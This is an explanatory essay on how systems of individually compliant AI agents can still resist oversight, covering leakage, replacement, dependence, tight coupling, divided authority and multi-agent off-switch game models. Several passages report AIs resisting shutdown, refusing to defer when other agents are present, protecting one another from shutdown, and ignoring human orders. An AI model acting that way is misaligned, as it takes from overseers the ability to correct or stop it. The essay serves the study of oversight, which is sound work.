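# How systems of AIs can resist oversight when no single AI does

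## What does it mean for a system to resist oversight when none of its AIs does?

AI safety research has mostly studied whether a single AI does what its owner wants and whether people can correct it or switch it off. But AIs increasingly buy from, supply and instruct other AIs, and people may need to stop what a whole group of them is doing. A group such as a market or a government office can carry on after an order to stop, even if every AI in it obeyed every order it received.

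A hypothetical fertiliser market shows how a system can resist oversight when none of its AIs does. The whole market buys 500 tonnes an hour, 100 of them through one wholesaler's AI agent. A regulator, worried that stocks will run out before the sowing season, orders the wholesaler to suspend its agent, and the agent stops at once. The sellers' agents now have unsold fertiliser, so they offer it to everyone else at a slightly lower price. Four other wholesalers' agents buy it because they have been told to buy when the price dips. The farms that the first wholesaler used to supply move their orders to these four. The regulator expected the market's purchases to fall to 400 tonnes an hour, but ten minutes after the suspension they are at 490.

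No agent in this story disobeyed anyone. If the regulator also suspended any of the other four, that agent would stop just as promptly.

### The terms

A *component* is one AI system, or one firm or office run largely by AI, within a larger system. An *intervention* is an action that people with authority take to stop, slow or change what a system does. *Component compliance* means that each component follows its instructions and the law, and lets people pause it, change it or switch it off. *System-level resistance* means that an intervention fails, comes undone or costs too much to carry out because of how the components interact, and it can occur alongside component compliance, as it does in the fertiliser market.

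*Corrigibility* is an older and narrower term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues applied it in 2015 to agents that allow people to switch them off, according to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016). Corrigibility is a disposition of one AI, whereas component compliance describes conduct, so a simple buying script can comply without having any view about its own shutdown.

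Compliance in this sense is a modest standard, and someone could fairly ask more of a well-designed agent. Had such an agent known about the suspension, it might have seen what the regulator wanted and left the fertiliser alone, but the other four agents saw only a cheap offer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation may see everything its own agents do and still not see the pattern across organisations to which they contribute. An agent that turned down every bargain that might stem from a suspension elsewhere would be a poor buyer, and its owner would soon replace it.

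### Leakage

The share of an intervention's expected effect that the rest of the system cancels by adjusting is its *leakage*:

leakage = 1 − (observed effect ÷ effect expected if nothing else adjusted)

The regulator expected purchases to fall by 100 tonnes an hour, but they fell by only 10, so leakage in the fertiliser market is 1 − 10/100, or 0.9. Leakage of zero means the intervention had its full effect, and leakage of one means the rest of the system cancelled it completely. Leakage can exceed one if news of the suspension sets off panic buying and purchases rise above their original level. It can also fall below zero if suspending one agent makes others stop buying and purchases fall by more than the regulator expected.

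Leakage measures how much of the effect was lost but doesn't explain why. Its denominator is a counterfactual that someone has to estimate, and the result depends on the quantity, period and boundary they choose. For example, leakage is zero if the regulator looks only at the suspended wholesaler, and close to zero across the whole market in the first minute, before the others have bought. High leakage also isn't necessarily bad. If the regulator suspended the agent by mistake, the leakage leaves the farmers better off.

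A real order from June 2026 shows that the choice of quantity can change whether an intervention appears to work. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, reports the company's objection that other public models offered comparable capability. The order worked if the quantity is access to those two models, and it reached further than its text required. If the quantity is access to the capability, and Anthropic was right, much of the effect may have been lost because users could switch to other companies' products. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so nobody outside it can say which quantity belongs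 in the formula.

### Three grades of resistance

If every component complies, then by definition an order that reaches all of them at once will stop the system. A system of compliant parts can therefore resist only some interventions. The grades of resistance differ in what keeps people from giving the order that would work.

In the mildest grade, people intervene and the system undoes the effect, as in the fertiliser market. Something similar can happen when someone stops a single agent during testing. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may already have delegated work, scheduled a future action or launched an independent program. Its saved instructions or changes to shared memory can go on affecting other agents, and stopping it may even trigger new activity. The paper proposes that a shutdown cover everything the agent has started, which requires good records of who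 gave which task to whom. If the records are poor, the evaluator may also have to interrupt unrelated work. Tracing the effects is harder in an open market. The four wholesalers who took up the fertiliser had no tie to the suspended agent, so no record of its tasks would have led the regulator to them.

Resistance reaches a more serious grade when the intervention would work but do too much harm. The regulator could suspend all five wholesalers' agents. That would stop all purchases and leakage, but farms would go without fertiliser in the sowing season. The relevant property is *dependence*, which is how much people would lose, and how soon, if the system stopped. In the testing setting, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a trusted replacement to take over before an agent stops, wherever a service must continue. If no replacement exists, the agent keeps running under that rule.

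Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, takes the same idea to an extreme in a story about a "production web" of automated companies. Some people appeal to their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown occurs. Only the people's dependence is relevant here, because they would go hungry without the companies even if every company complied with a shutdown. Companies that would fight a war to stay open are resisting oversight themselves.

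In the last grade, no one has the authority to intervene, or no one can do so quickly enough. The five wholesalers might be in four countries, for example, or an order might take a day to sign while agents reroute purchases in ten minutes. Perez argues that the law is badly prepared for activity whose control is divided among many actors. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

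Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic, informational and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. Because the incidents cover AI harm in general, they show how seldom anyone stops a harmful AI, not how often a group of compliant AIs defeats an attempt to stop it. A gap in the law counts as system-level resistance only when it arises because the activity is spread over parts that answer to different owners and governments.

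### A weak claim and a strong one

Writers on this subject often run two claims together.

The weak claim is that an AI may accept shutdown when people test it alone but refuse it when other AIs are active. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model. The model extends the off-switch game, in which an AI unsure of what people want chooses between acting and waiting for their approval. The paper uses the term *emergent incorrigibility* for the result that agents that would each defer to a human when alone stop deferring when others are present. Under the weak claim, there is always some particular AI that fails to defer, and testing it alongside other AIs could reveal the failure that testing it alone missed.

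The strong claim is that each AI accepts shutdown both alone and among other agents, yet the system still resists oversight. The fertiliser market is an example. All five of its buyers would pass any shutdown test, however many other agents took part.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Agrawal and colleagues also find conditions under which a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, but agents that met those conditions could still buy up the suspended wholesaler's fertiliser. The two claims also call for different remedies. If the weak claim describes the problem, developers can train and test AIs in groups. If the strong claim does, better-behaved AIs will not solve it, and somebody has to change the market, widen the regulator's reach or keep spare capacity outside the system.

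In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) come close to the strong claim when they write that "local compliance can aggregate into collective failure" even if every model is individually aligned. But they define emergent systemic risk more loosely, as any collective property that arises from interaction, cannot be detected by evaluating single models, and makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. This definition covers both a market of obedient buyers and an AI that misbehaves only when interacting with other AIs. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) also argues that groups often lack the safety properties of their members. For corrigibility, he relies on the result of Agrawal and colleagues, which supports the weak claim.

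The weak claim is a borderline case for this subject, because an AI that stops deferring when it is among other AIs is itself no longer complying. Models that protect one another from shutdown fall outside the subject, as do the 2026 incidents in which agents coordinated against their instructions, because in both cases the individual AIs disobeyed.

### Where the idea comes from

The strong claim is the older of the two. It began in a speculative blog post, *Ascended Economy?*, in which Alexander (2016) imagined algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell to other algorithm-run companies, until economic activity has no connection with human purposes. One of his examples is leakage, though he doesn't call it that. If a government banned Uber, somebody could write another app that took payment in Bitcoin and offered a cut to anyone who lent it computing power. The government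 could arrest the programmer, but to end the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

Companies are created to sell to people, or to companies that sell to people, so Alexander thought a closed loop (a steel mine that sells only to a maker of mining robots, which sells only to the mine) would form only by accident. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before an economy of such loops had time to grow.

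When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and in both cases looked for the one person or machine whose different behaviour would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural" perspective for the many situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Leakage quantifies that comparison. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), stressed that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. System-level resistance is a narrower idea and therefore easier to pin down, since one can check whether a specific system resists a specific intervention.

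A few weeks after Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a world in which AI grows very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profit or reported crime. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, together work against any large attempt at repair. This is resistance through cost, because states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. But the essay also describes AIs that do not comply individually. Its automated corporations turn to extortion and theft, and its second half concerns AIs that seek influence for themselves, to the point where military commanders find their orders ignored.

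In a 2021 essay, Critch called the pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. He concluded that aligning or shutting down individual AIs or companies would not be enough to avert the worst RAAPs, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them.

Longer academic papers took up the idea in 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogued ways that groups of AIs can go wrong, and argued that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may produce disastrous outcomes together. Their catalogue deals mostly with how harm arises and less with whether people could then stop it. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the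 state, where they fear a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

### Does "resist" imply a will?

People resist arrest because they want to stay free. A fertiliser market has no desires, so saying that it resists a regulator may seem to imply a hidden mind. This worry is reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that talk of machine desire or resentment makes danger seem to depend on human-like hostility and distracts from its causes. Critch advises against treating RAAPs as agents, and looks instead for the control loops that keep them going, such as competitive pressure to produce.

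Hammond and colleagues are more willing to speak of collective goals. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. Ascribing the goal of building a mound to a termite colony predicts its behaviour well, though it may be unreasonable to ascribe that goal to a single termite. They suggest that a group of AIs that come to rely on one another might likewise act as if it aimed to preserve itself, though no member has that aim. They call such discussions speculative and know of no example among advanced AI agents.

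The definition of system-level resistance neither requires nor rules out that the system has a goal. It mentions an intervention, a result, and a cause in how the parts interact, and it uses "resist" in the sense that a wire resists a current. Unsold stock, a dip in price and four standing instructions to buy explain everything that happened in the fertiliser market. Ascribing a goal to the market would be useful only if it predicted something those facts do not, such as purchases recovering by some new route after the regulator had also fixed the price.

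## What makes the whole resist when each part complies?

A system can recover from an intervention without having any goal, as long as its parts react to one another in ways that cancel the change. For example, rivals may replace whatever the overseer removes. Other mechanisms delay or prevent intervention: people depend on the system, trouble spreads faster than they can act, nobody has authority over the whole, or those who profit from the system pressure the overseer. None of these mechanisms requires a disobedient AI, and researchers described most of them long before AI agents existed.

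### Control loops

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch introduces the RAAP with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. It is also agnostic about who does what, because different people may take the lead and whoever is in front picks the route. Taking the leader aside therefore won't stop the walk. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

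He suspects that any process this robust has a control loop behind it, which detects a gap between how things are and some reference point and acts to close it. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room gets too cold, so opening a window cools the room less than one might expect. On the walk, the straggler sees the gap and speeds up. In a market, a shortage raises the price, and anyone who can produce more does so.

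Critch's main example is competitive pressure to produce. It rewards companies that automate, whether they start with their managers or their engineers, so one can predict the trend without knowing who will carry it out. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that "agent-agnostic" describes settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the conduct of particular firms does. In such settings, an analyst would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulator.

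The concept is easier to illustrate than to test because almost any persistent trend looks like a RAAP in hindsight. To make a testable claim, someone has to specify which quantity the loop holds steady, who reacts when it changes, and how fast. These details can be specified for the fertiliser market, where four buyers responded to a dip in price within ten minutes. They are much harder to specify for "competitive pressure" across a whole economy.

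### Policy resistance

Jay Forrester, a management professor at MIT, described a similar pattern fifty years before Critch. He built computer models of companies and cities out of feedback loops, a method now known as system dynamics. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that most policies people use to change social systems have little effect.

His main example is a poor city district where officials build cheap housing. The housing attracts people on low incomes, who keep arriving until there are too few jobs for them and living standards fall so far that the district is no more attractive than anywhere else. The new buildings also occupy land that employers could have used. Everyone acts reasonably and legally, but poverty gets worse, and officials respond by building more housing.

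Forrester thought that every social system has a few points where a small push has a large effect, but that people rarely look in the right place and often push the wrong way when they find one. In the city, he wanted officials to reduce the stock of cheap housing, but that advice is only as good as his model, whose structure he had assumed. In one run of his model of the world, he halved the normal birth rate. The population fell at first, but better living conditions then pushed it up again. In another run, the quality of life had dropped far enough by 2020 to end population growth, whereas the real population was still growing. His models show how a system could cancel a policy's effect, but they are poor evidence of how much of that effect a real system would cancel.

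Donella Meadows, who worked in the same tradition, explained this *policy resistance* in *Thinking in Systems*. Each actor watches some quantity and acts when it differs from the actor's goal. When police seize drugs at the border, street prices rise, and suppliers spend the extra profit on planes and boats to evade the patrols. The supply ends up roughly where it began, although everyone is working harder. Replacing one actor changes little, because the newcomer faces the same incentives and has the same limited information.

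Meadows also describes Romania's 1967 ban on abortion for women under 45. The birth rate rose sharply, then slowly fell almost to its old level, mainly because women turned to dangerous illegal abortions, and the maternal death rate tripled. Leakage was low at first and high later, so anyone evaluating the ban early would have judged it a success. But the drug suppliers and the Romanian women broke the law, so in neither case did the parts comply. Forrester's city is only a model, but it is a closer match for a system of obedient AIs.

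### Replacement by rivals

Removing one part of a system has little effect when the other parts take over its work. Suppose that ten firms each supply 10 units a month of something harmful. A regulator suspends one firm, expecting the harmful output to fall from 100 units to 90. The firm's customers go to the other nine, each of which supplies one extra unit, so the total falls only to 99. Leakage, the share of the expected reduction that is lost to replacement, is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

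The effect of the regulator suspending more firms depends on how much the rest can expand. The table compares two cases. In one, each remaining firm can add at most one unit. In the other, the remaining firms can grow without limit, and customers replace nine-tenths of what they lose.

| Firms suspended | Output, limited expansion | Leakage | Output, free expansion | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
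| 1 | 99 | 0.9 | 99 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.4 | 98 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.1 | 95 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.01 | 91 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suspending the first firm has the same effect in both cases, so the regulator could not learn which case applies from a trial on one firm. With free expansion, suspending nine of the ten firms cuts the harm by only 9 percent. Suspending all ten brings leakage to zero but also stops the useful goods. A cap of 5 units per firm would halve the harmful output without reducing the useful goods, provided the regulator can distinguish between them and nobody starts an eleventh firm.

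AI services can expand more easily than factories, since a provider can serve new customers by renting more computers. But a rival's product may not be as good. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 illustrates both points. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company complied on the day it received the order, although it objected to how the government had handled the matter. Anthropic's statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), said that customers kept access to all its other models.

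Customers could also switch to another provider. Fortune (2026) reported that the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. The DeepSeek model cost $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A customer with ordinary needs could therefore save money by switching, but DeepSeek was not a full substitute for anyone who needed the newest capabilities. Rivals also had little time to catch up, because the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). These reports do not count how many customers switched, so they show that replacement was possible but not how large the leakage was.

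### Dependence and the date when stopping stops paying

Dependence on a system of AIs can keep people from shutting the whole system down. A shutdown becomes more disruptive as more people adopt the system, while evidence of harm may take years to arrive. A simple model shows how the order to shut down can come too late.

Suppose that freight companies hand their scheduling to AI, and that the share of companies doing so, *a*, rises by 10 percentage points a year. Returning to manual scheduling would prevent future harm worth 60*a* billion dollars but cost 100*a*² billion. The cost rises faster than *a* because a company that goes back needs trained staff and partners who still schedule manually, and both become scarcer as others automate.

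Stopping pays as long as 60*a* > 100*a*², which means *a* < 0.6. Adoption reaches 60 percent after six years, and after that stopping costs more than it saves. At 40 percent adoption, stopping would prevent $24 billion of harm at a cost of $16 billion. At 80 percent, it would prevent $48 billion of harm but cost $64 billion, so a sensible government would leave the system running.

Now suppose that the harm becomes visible at 30 percent adoption, and that the government takes two years to investigate and decide. The harm becomes visible in year three and the decision comes in year five, a year before the last date for stopping. If adoption is twice as fast, the harm becomes visible after 18 months, but the investigation still takes two years, so the decision comes after three and a half years. By then 70 percent of companies have adopted the system, and the last date for stopping passed six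 months earlier.

The model has a last date for stopping only because the burden of stopping grows faster than the harm. If both grew in proportion to adoption, stopping would be either always worthwhile or never worthwhile. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives one theoretical reason why the burden might accelerate. In that paper's model, a user's benefit is the quality of the outcome divided by the effort spent, and delegating to AI raises it at first. Past some level of adoption, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to check the work. Each person still gains by delegating, but the group ends up worse off. Losing that ability would also make it harder to go back and to notice that anything is wrong.

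This timing problem is called *Collingridge's dilemma*, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.

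Waiting alone does not produce the missing knowledge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into social and economic life, which is why the freight model ties evidence to adoption. Collingridge attributes the rising cost to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. The model's squared term represents this crudely, since the number of possible links among companies grows roughly with the square of the number of companies.

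*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible" decades before AI researchers used the word for agents. A decision is corrigible in his sense if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it at little expense. In the freight example, companies could keep trained staff and a working fallback. If that cut the cost of stopping from 100*a*² to 75*a*², stopping would be worthwhile until adoption reached 80 percent, so even the late decision at 70 percent would be in time.

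But the fallback costs money too. Croy objects that nobody can judge how much to spend on correctability without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy would settle for including some correctable options among those under development. His objection is weaker when the worry is a sudden stop, because a freight company can estimate what a week without scheduling would cost even if it can't predict how automated freight will change society.

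### Speed and tight coupling

An overseer may have the right order available and still give it too late. A system is *tightly coupled* if its parts affect each other so directly and quickly that trouble spreads before anyone can act. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the marks of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

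Perrow distinguishes coupling from *complexity*, by which he means that parts can interact in ways nobody planned. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can cover for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred together, though the staff could easily have handled them one at a time. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not looked at the problem afresh.

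Speed matters because an error can spread widely before a supervisor steps in. Suppose a false price reaches one firm in a market of 1,000, and every affected firm passes it to one new firm each minute. The number of affected firms doubles every minute, so a supervisor who steps in after five minutes finds 32 of them. After ten minutes, the error has reached the whole market. An automatic rule such as a trading halt removes the delay, but somebody has to write it before knowing what will go wrong.

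Giving one person a master switch doesn't fully solve the problem either. Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top see the whole system. But he thinks complex systems need local control, because only the people close to a fault can work out what is happening, and he doubts that an organisation can have both. Critch adds that people often respond to the problems of tight coupling by coupling the system even more tightly.

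A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that organisations can run such systems safely through training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, and that High Reliability Theory fared worse. Perrow is hardly a neutral judge, but he concedes that most hazardous systems have become simpler or looser over time, as air traffic control did when it introduced narrow routes and rules on separation. He also concedes that catastrophes need bad luck, so a system that nobody can correct in time will not necessarily cause one. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the same potential, none of which met the other conditions for a disaster.

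### Divided authority

An overseer whose authority ends at a border can stop only the part of a system inside it. Rivals elsewhere then take over the work that was stopped, which gives each government a reason not to act.

Suppose each of the ten firms is in a different country, and suspending a firm costs its host country $5 million. A government that acts alone spends $5 million to cut the harmful output by 1 unit. If all ten act together, they spend $50 million to cut it by 100 units, which is a tenth of the cost per unit. But every government would rather wait for the others, and the firm in any country that holds out gains customers. In Critch's Production Web story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Critch also cites policy research showing that competition has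 produced races to the top.

Governments may not notice the problem. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly responsible for it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the knowledge needed to act may also be out of any single agent's reach. If one of the ten governments suspends its firm while the other nine do nothing, that government can see that its firm has stopped and may call the suspension a success. Only someone who adds up all ten countries' output would see that the total has fallen by just 1 unit, to 99. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accordingly treats general-purpose agents under "polycentric governance", where several authorities share control, as a separate setting with its own failures.

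### Pressure on the overseer

An overseer with enough authority, time and information may still withdraw an order to stop a system, or never give it, because those who benefit from the system object. This pressure differs from dependence, where stopping the system would hurt the public. It can work even when stopping would help the public, because the system's benefits go to a few people while its harm is spread over many.

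Suppose each of the ten firms earns $2 million a year from the harmful output, which costs 20 million people $2 each. The total harm is $40 million, twice the total profit. But each firm would spend $1 million on lawyers and lobbyists to protect its profit, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $2. Lobbying is legal, so every firm still counts as compliant.

Pressure can also distort what overseers learn. Perrow observes that accident investigators usually blame the operators first. Replacing or retraining operators is cheaper for the company than overhauling a faulty design. He also describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading currencies with its premiums than by preventing losses. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, who had to approve risky buildings to bring in more premiums. Nobody had to lobby the inspectors, because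 their own employer no longer profited from safety. The trading profits covered the extra claims, while the public suffered more fires and explosions.

### What AI adds, and when resistance is useful

None of these mechanisms needs AI. Spreading trouble within seconds does take automation, but simple programs can do that.

AI mostly strengthens these mechanisms. It brings replacement closer to free expansion, because agents can find a new supplier within minutes and providers can run more copies of a model. It can deepen dependence as people lose the skills they would need to take over. It worsens the problem of divided authority, because a company can move its agents to servers in another country more easily than a factory. Its effect on lobbying is less direct and comes mainly from the wealth that automated firms might accumulate.

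AI also replaces people who might have interfered. A human buyer at one of the fertiliser wholesalers could have heard about the suspension, guessed its purpose and declined to buy, or told a journalist. An agent that follows its instructions and sees only a cheap offer will do neither. But AI could also help overseers by tracking a whole market and reacting as fast as the agents in it. Critch stresses that not all RAAPs are bad, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among providers of regulation, so that oversight keeps pace with the technology.

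Some of the features that make a harmful system hard to stop would make a useful one reliable. Meadows points out that the same kind of feedback loop that defeats a policy also keeps the human body at 37°C. Replacing a failed supplier keeps food in the shops. Divided authority limits the damage that one mistaken or corrupt official can do, and the freedom to lobby lets people contest a bad order. Dependence and tight coupling offer no such protection and make a system both harder to correct and more dangerous when it fails, although the arrangements that create them are often cheaper to run. Keeping trained staff and spare stock would therefore make the ten firms safer to stop without weakening their customers' protection against a failed supplier. A master switch would also make the firms easier to stop, but someone with no good reason to stop them could use it too.

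## Can AIs that each accept shutdown form a group that does not?

A master switch helps only if the AIs connected to it don't interfere with it. Researchers have worked out when a single AI would not interfere, and Agrawal and colleagues asked whether the same result holds for several AIs under one overseer.

### One agent and its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot considers an action that will affect a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for her but isn't sure how much the action is worth to her, on a scale where the robot being switched off is worth zero.

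Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Her veto is valuable to the robot because she knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't. With such a person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

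But people sometimes decide wrongly. If they do so with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the robot stops waiting once *q* exceeds 0.4. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler, alone, to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch.

The paper's main model of human error assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows an action worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where β measures how irrational she is. If β is 1, she allows an action worth +3 about 95 percent of the time, one worth +1 about 73 percent of the time and one worth −1 about 27 percent of the time. Her mistakes disappear as β approaches zero, and her decisions become closer to random as it grows.

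Agrawal and colleagues derive a simple rule from this model. They describe the robot's belief about the action's value as a bell curve, and show that the robot waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

Here μ, the centre of the bell curve, is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and |μ| is the absolute value of that estimate. The standard deviation σ measures how unsure the robot is. The robot acts without asking if μ is above the limit and switches itself off if μ is below minus the limit. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. Doubling the robot's uncertainty σ raises the limit to 2, while doubling the person's irrationality β lowers it to 0.25.

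The proof uses a property of bell curves. For an action worth *u*, the average benefit of giving the person a veto is −*u*/(1 + e^(*u*/β)), which is positive for harmful actions and negative for useful ones. This expression is the product of −*u*, a weight that is the same for *u* and −*u*, and e^(−*u*/2β). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−*u*/2β) moves its centre down by σ²/2β and leaves its width unchanged. When μ = σ²/2β, the new centre is zero, so the benefits and losses cancel and the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting.

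A designer can't simply make the robot very uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot with too much uncertainty chooses poorly among the actions it could propose, and that this problem grows with the number of options. The overseer's ability matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may be too slow to process the information they need to decide well, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. An AI trading at that speed would have good reason to set β high and act without asking.

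Other papers question whether uncertainty is enough to make even one AI accept shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which studies AIs that learn what people value, points out that a programming mistake could leave an AI certain of something false. To be reliably corrigible, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI that knows things the person doesn't sometimes avoids shutdown, even though it is trying to help and the person is perfectly rational.

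### Two agents and one overseer

Early work on corrigibility covered some groups of AIs. In 2015, Soares and colleagues included a requirement that an AI should have reason to create sub-agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. That requirement doesn't help when the agents come from different developers and neither created the other.

Agrawal and colleagues give each agent its own action and the same three options as the robot. The agents choose at the same time. If both wait, the overseer allows both actions, only agent 1's, only agent 2's, or neither. She is again more likely to pick a better outcome than a worse one. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be.

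An agent is *individually corrigible* if it waits when all the others have switched themselves off. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium where no agent chooses at random, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. One equilibrium that fails the second condition is enough to make a group incorrigible, even if the agents might settle on one that meets it.

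The label "incorrigible" covers some harmless cases. It applies to an agent that would rather switch itself off than wait, although such an agent poses no threat to the overseer. In some of the cases that Agrawal and colleagues plot, one agent waits and the other switches itself off in equilibrium, so the group counts as incorrigible even though neither agent overrides the overseer.

Two corrigible agents do form a corrigible group if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. Suppose two advertising campaigns have separate budgets and reach different customers. The outcome of campaign 2 then adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which option is best. An agent that would wait when alone therefore also waits whatever the other does. The result holds for any number of agents and any beliefs. Conversely, a group with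 additive values is corrigible only if every member is.

When values do not add, agent 1 has to consider what its action contributes given what agent 2 is doing. If *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) is the joint value of both actions, and agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1's *marginal contribution* is

*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 waits in this situation if and only if its belief about *z* passes the single-agent test. In the additive case *z* equals *u*₁, so agent 1 has already passed this test. In other cases *z* has a different mean and spread from *u*₁, so passing the test for *u*₁ is little evidence of passing it for *z*.

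Even a small departure from additivity can change whether an agent waits or acts. Suppose σ and β are 1, so the limit is 0.5, and agent 1 values its action at 0.4. Alone, it waits. If running both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, the mean of *z* is 0.55 and agent 1 acts. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call the additive case "knife-edge". The term is fair for the guarantee, which fails for some beliefs as soon as values stop adding exactly, but less so for a typical agent. With the same bonus, an agent that valued its action at 0.2 would have a marginal contribution of 0.35 and would still wait.

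### The advertising example

In the paper's main example, two campaigns share a budget. Each has an AI agent, and one marketing manager can stop either of them. A campaign that runs alone gets the whole budget. If both run, campaign 1 gets 40 percent and campaign 2 gets 60 percent, so the joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager's β is 1, so the limit for an agent on its own is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below that limit, each agent waits if the other has switched off, expecting 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

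Now suppose agent 2 launches its campaign without asking. Agent 1's marginal contribution is

*z* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂

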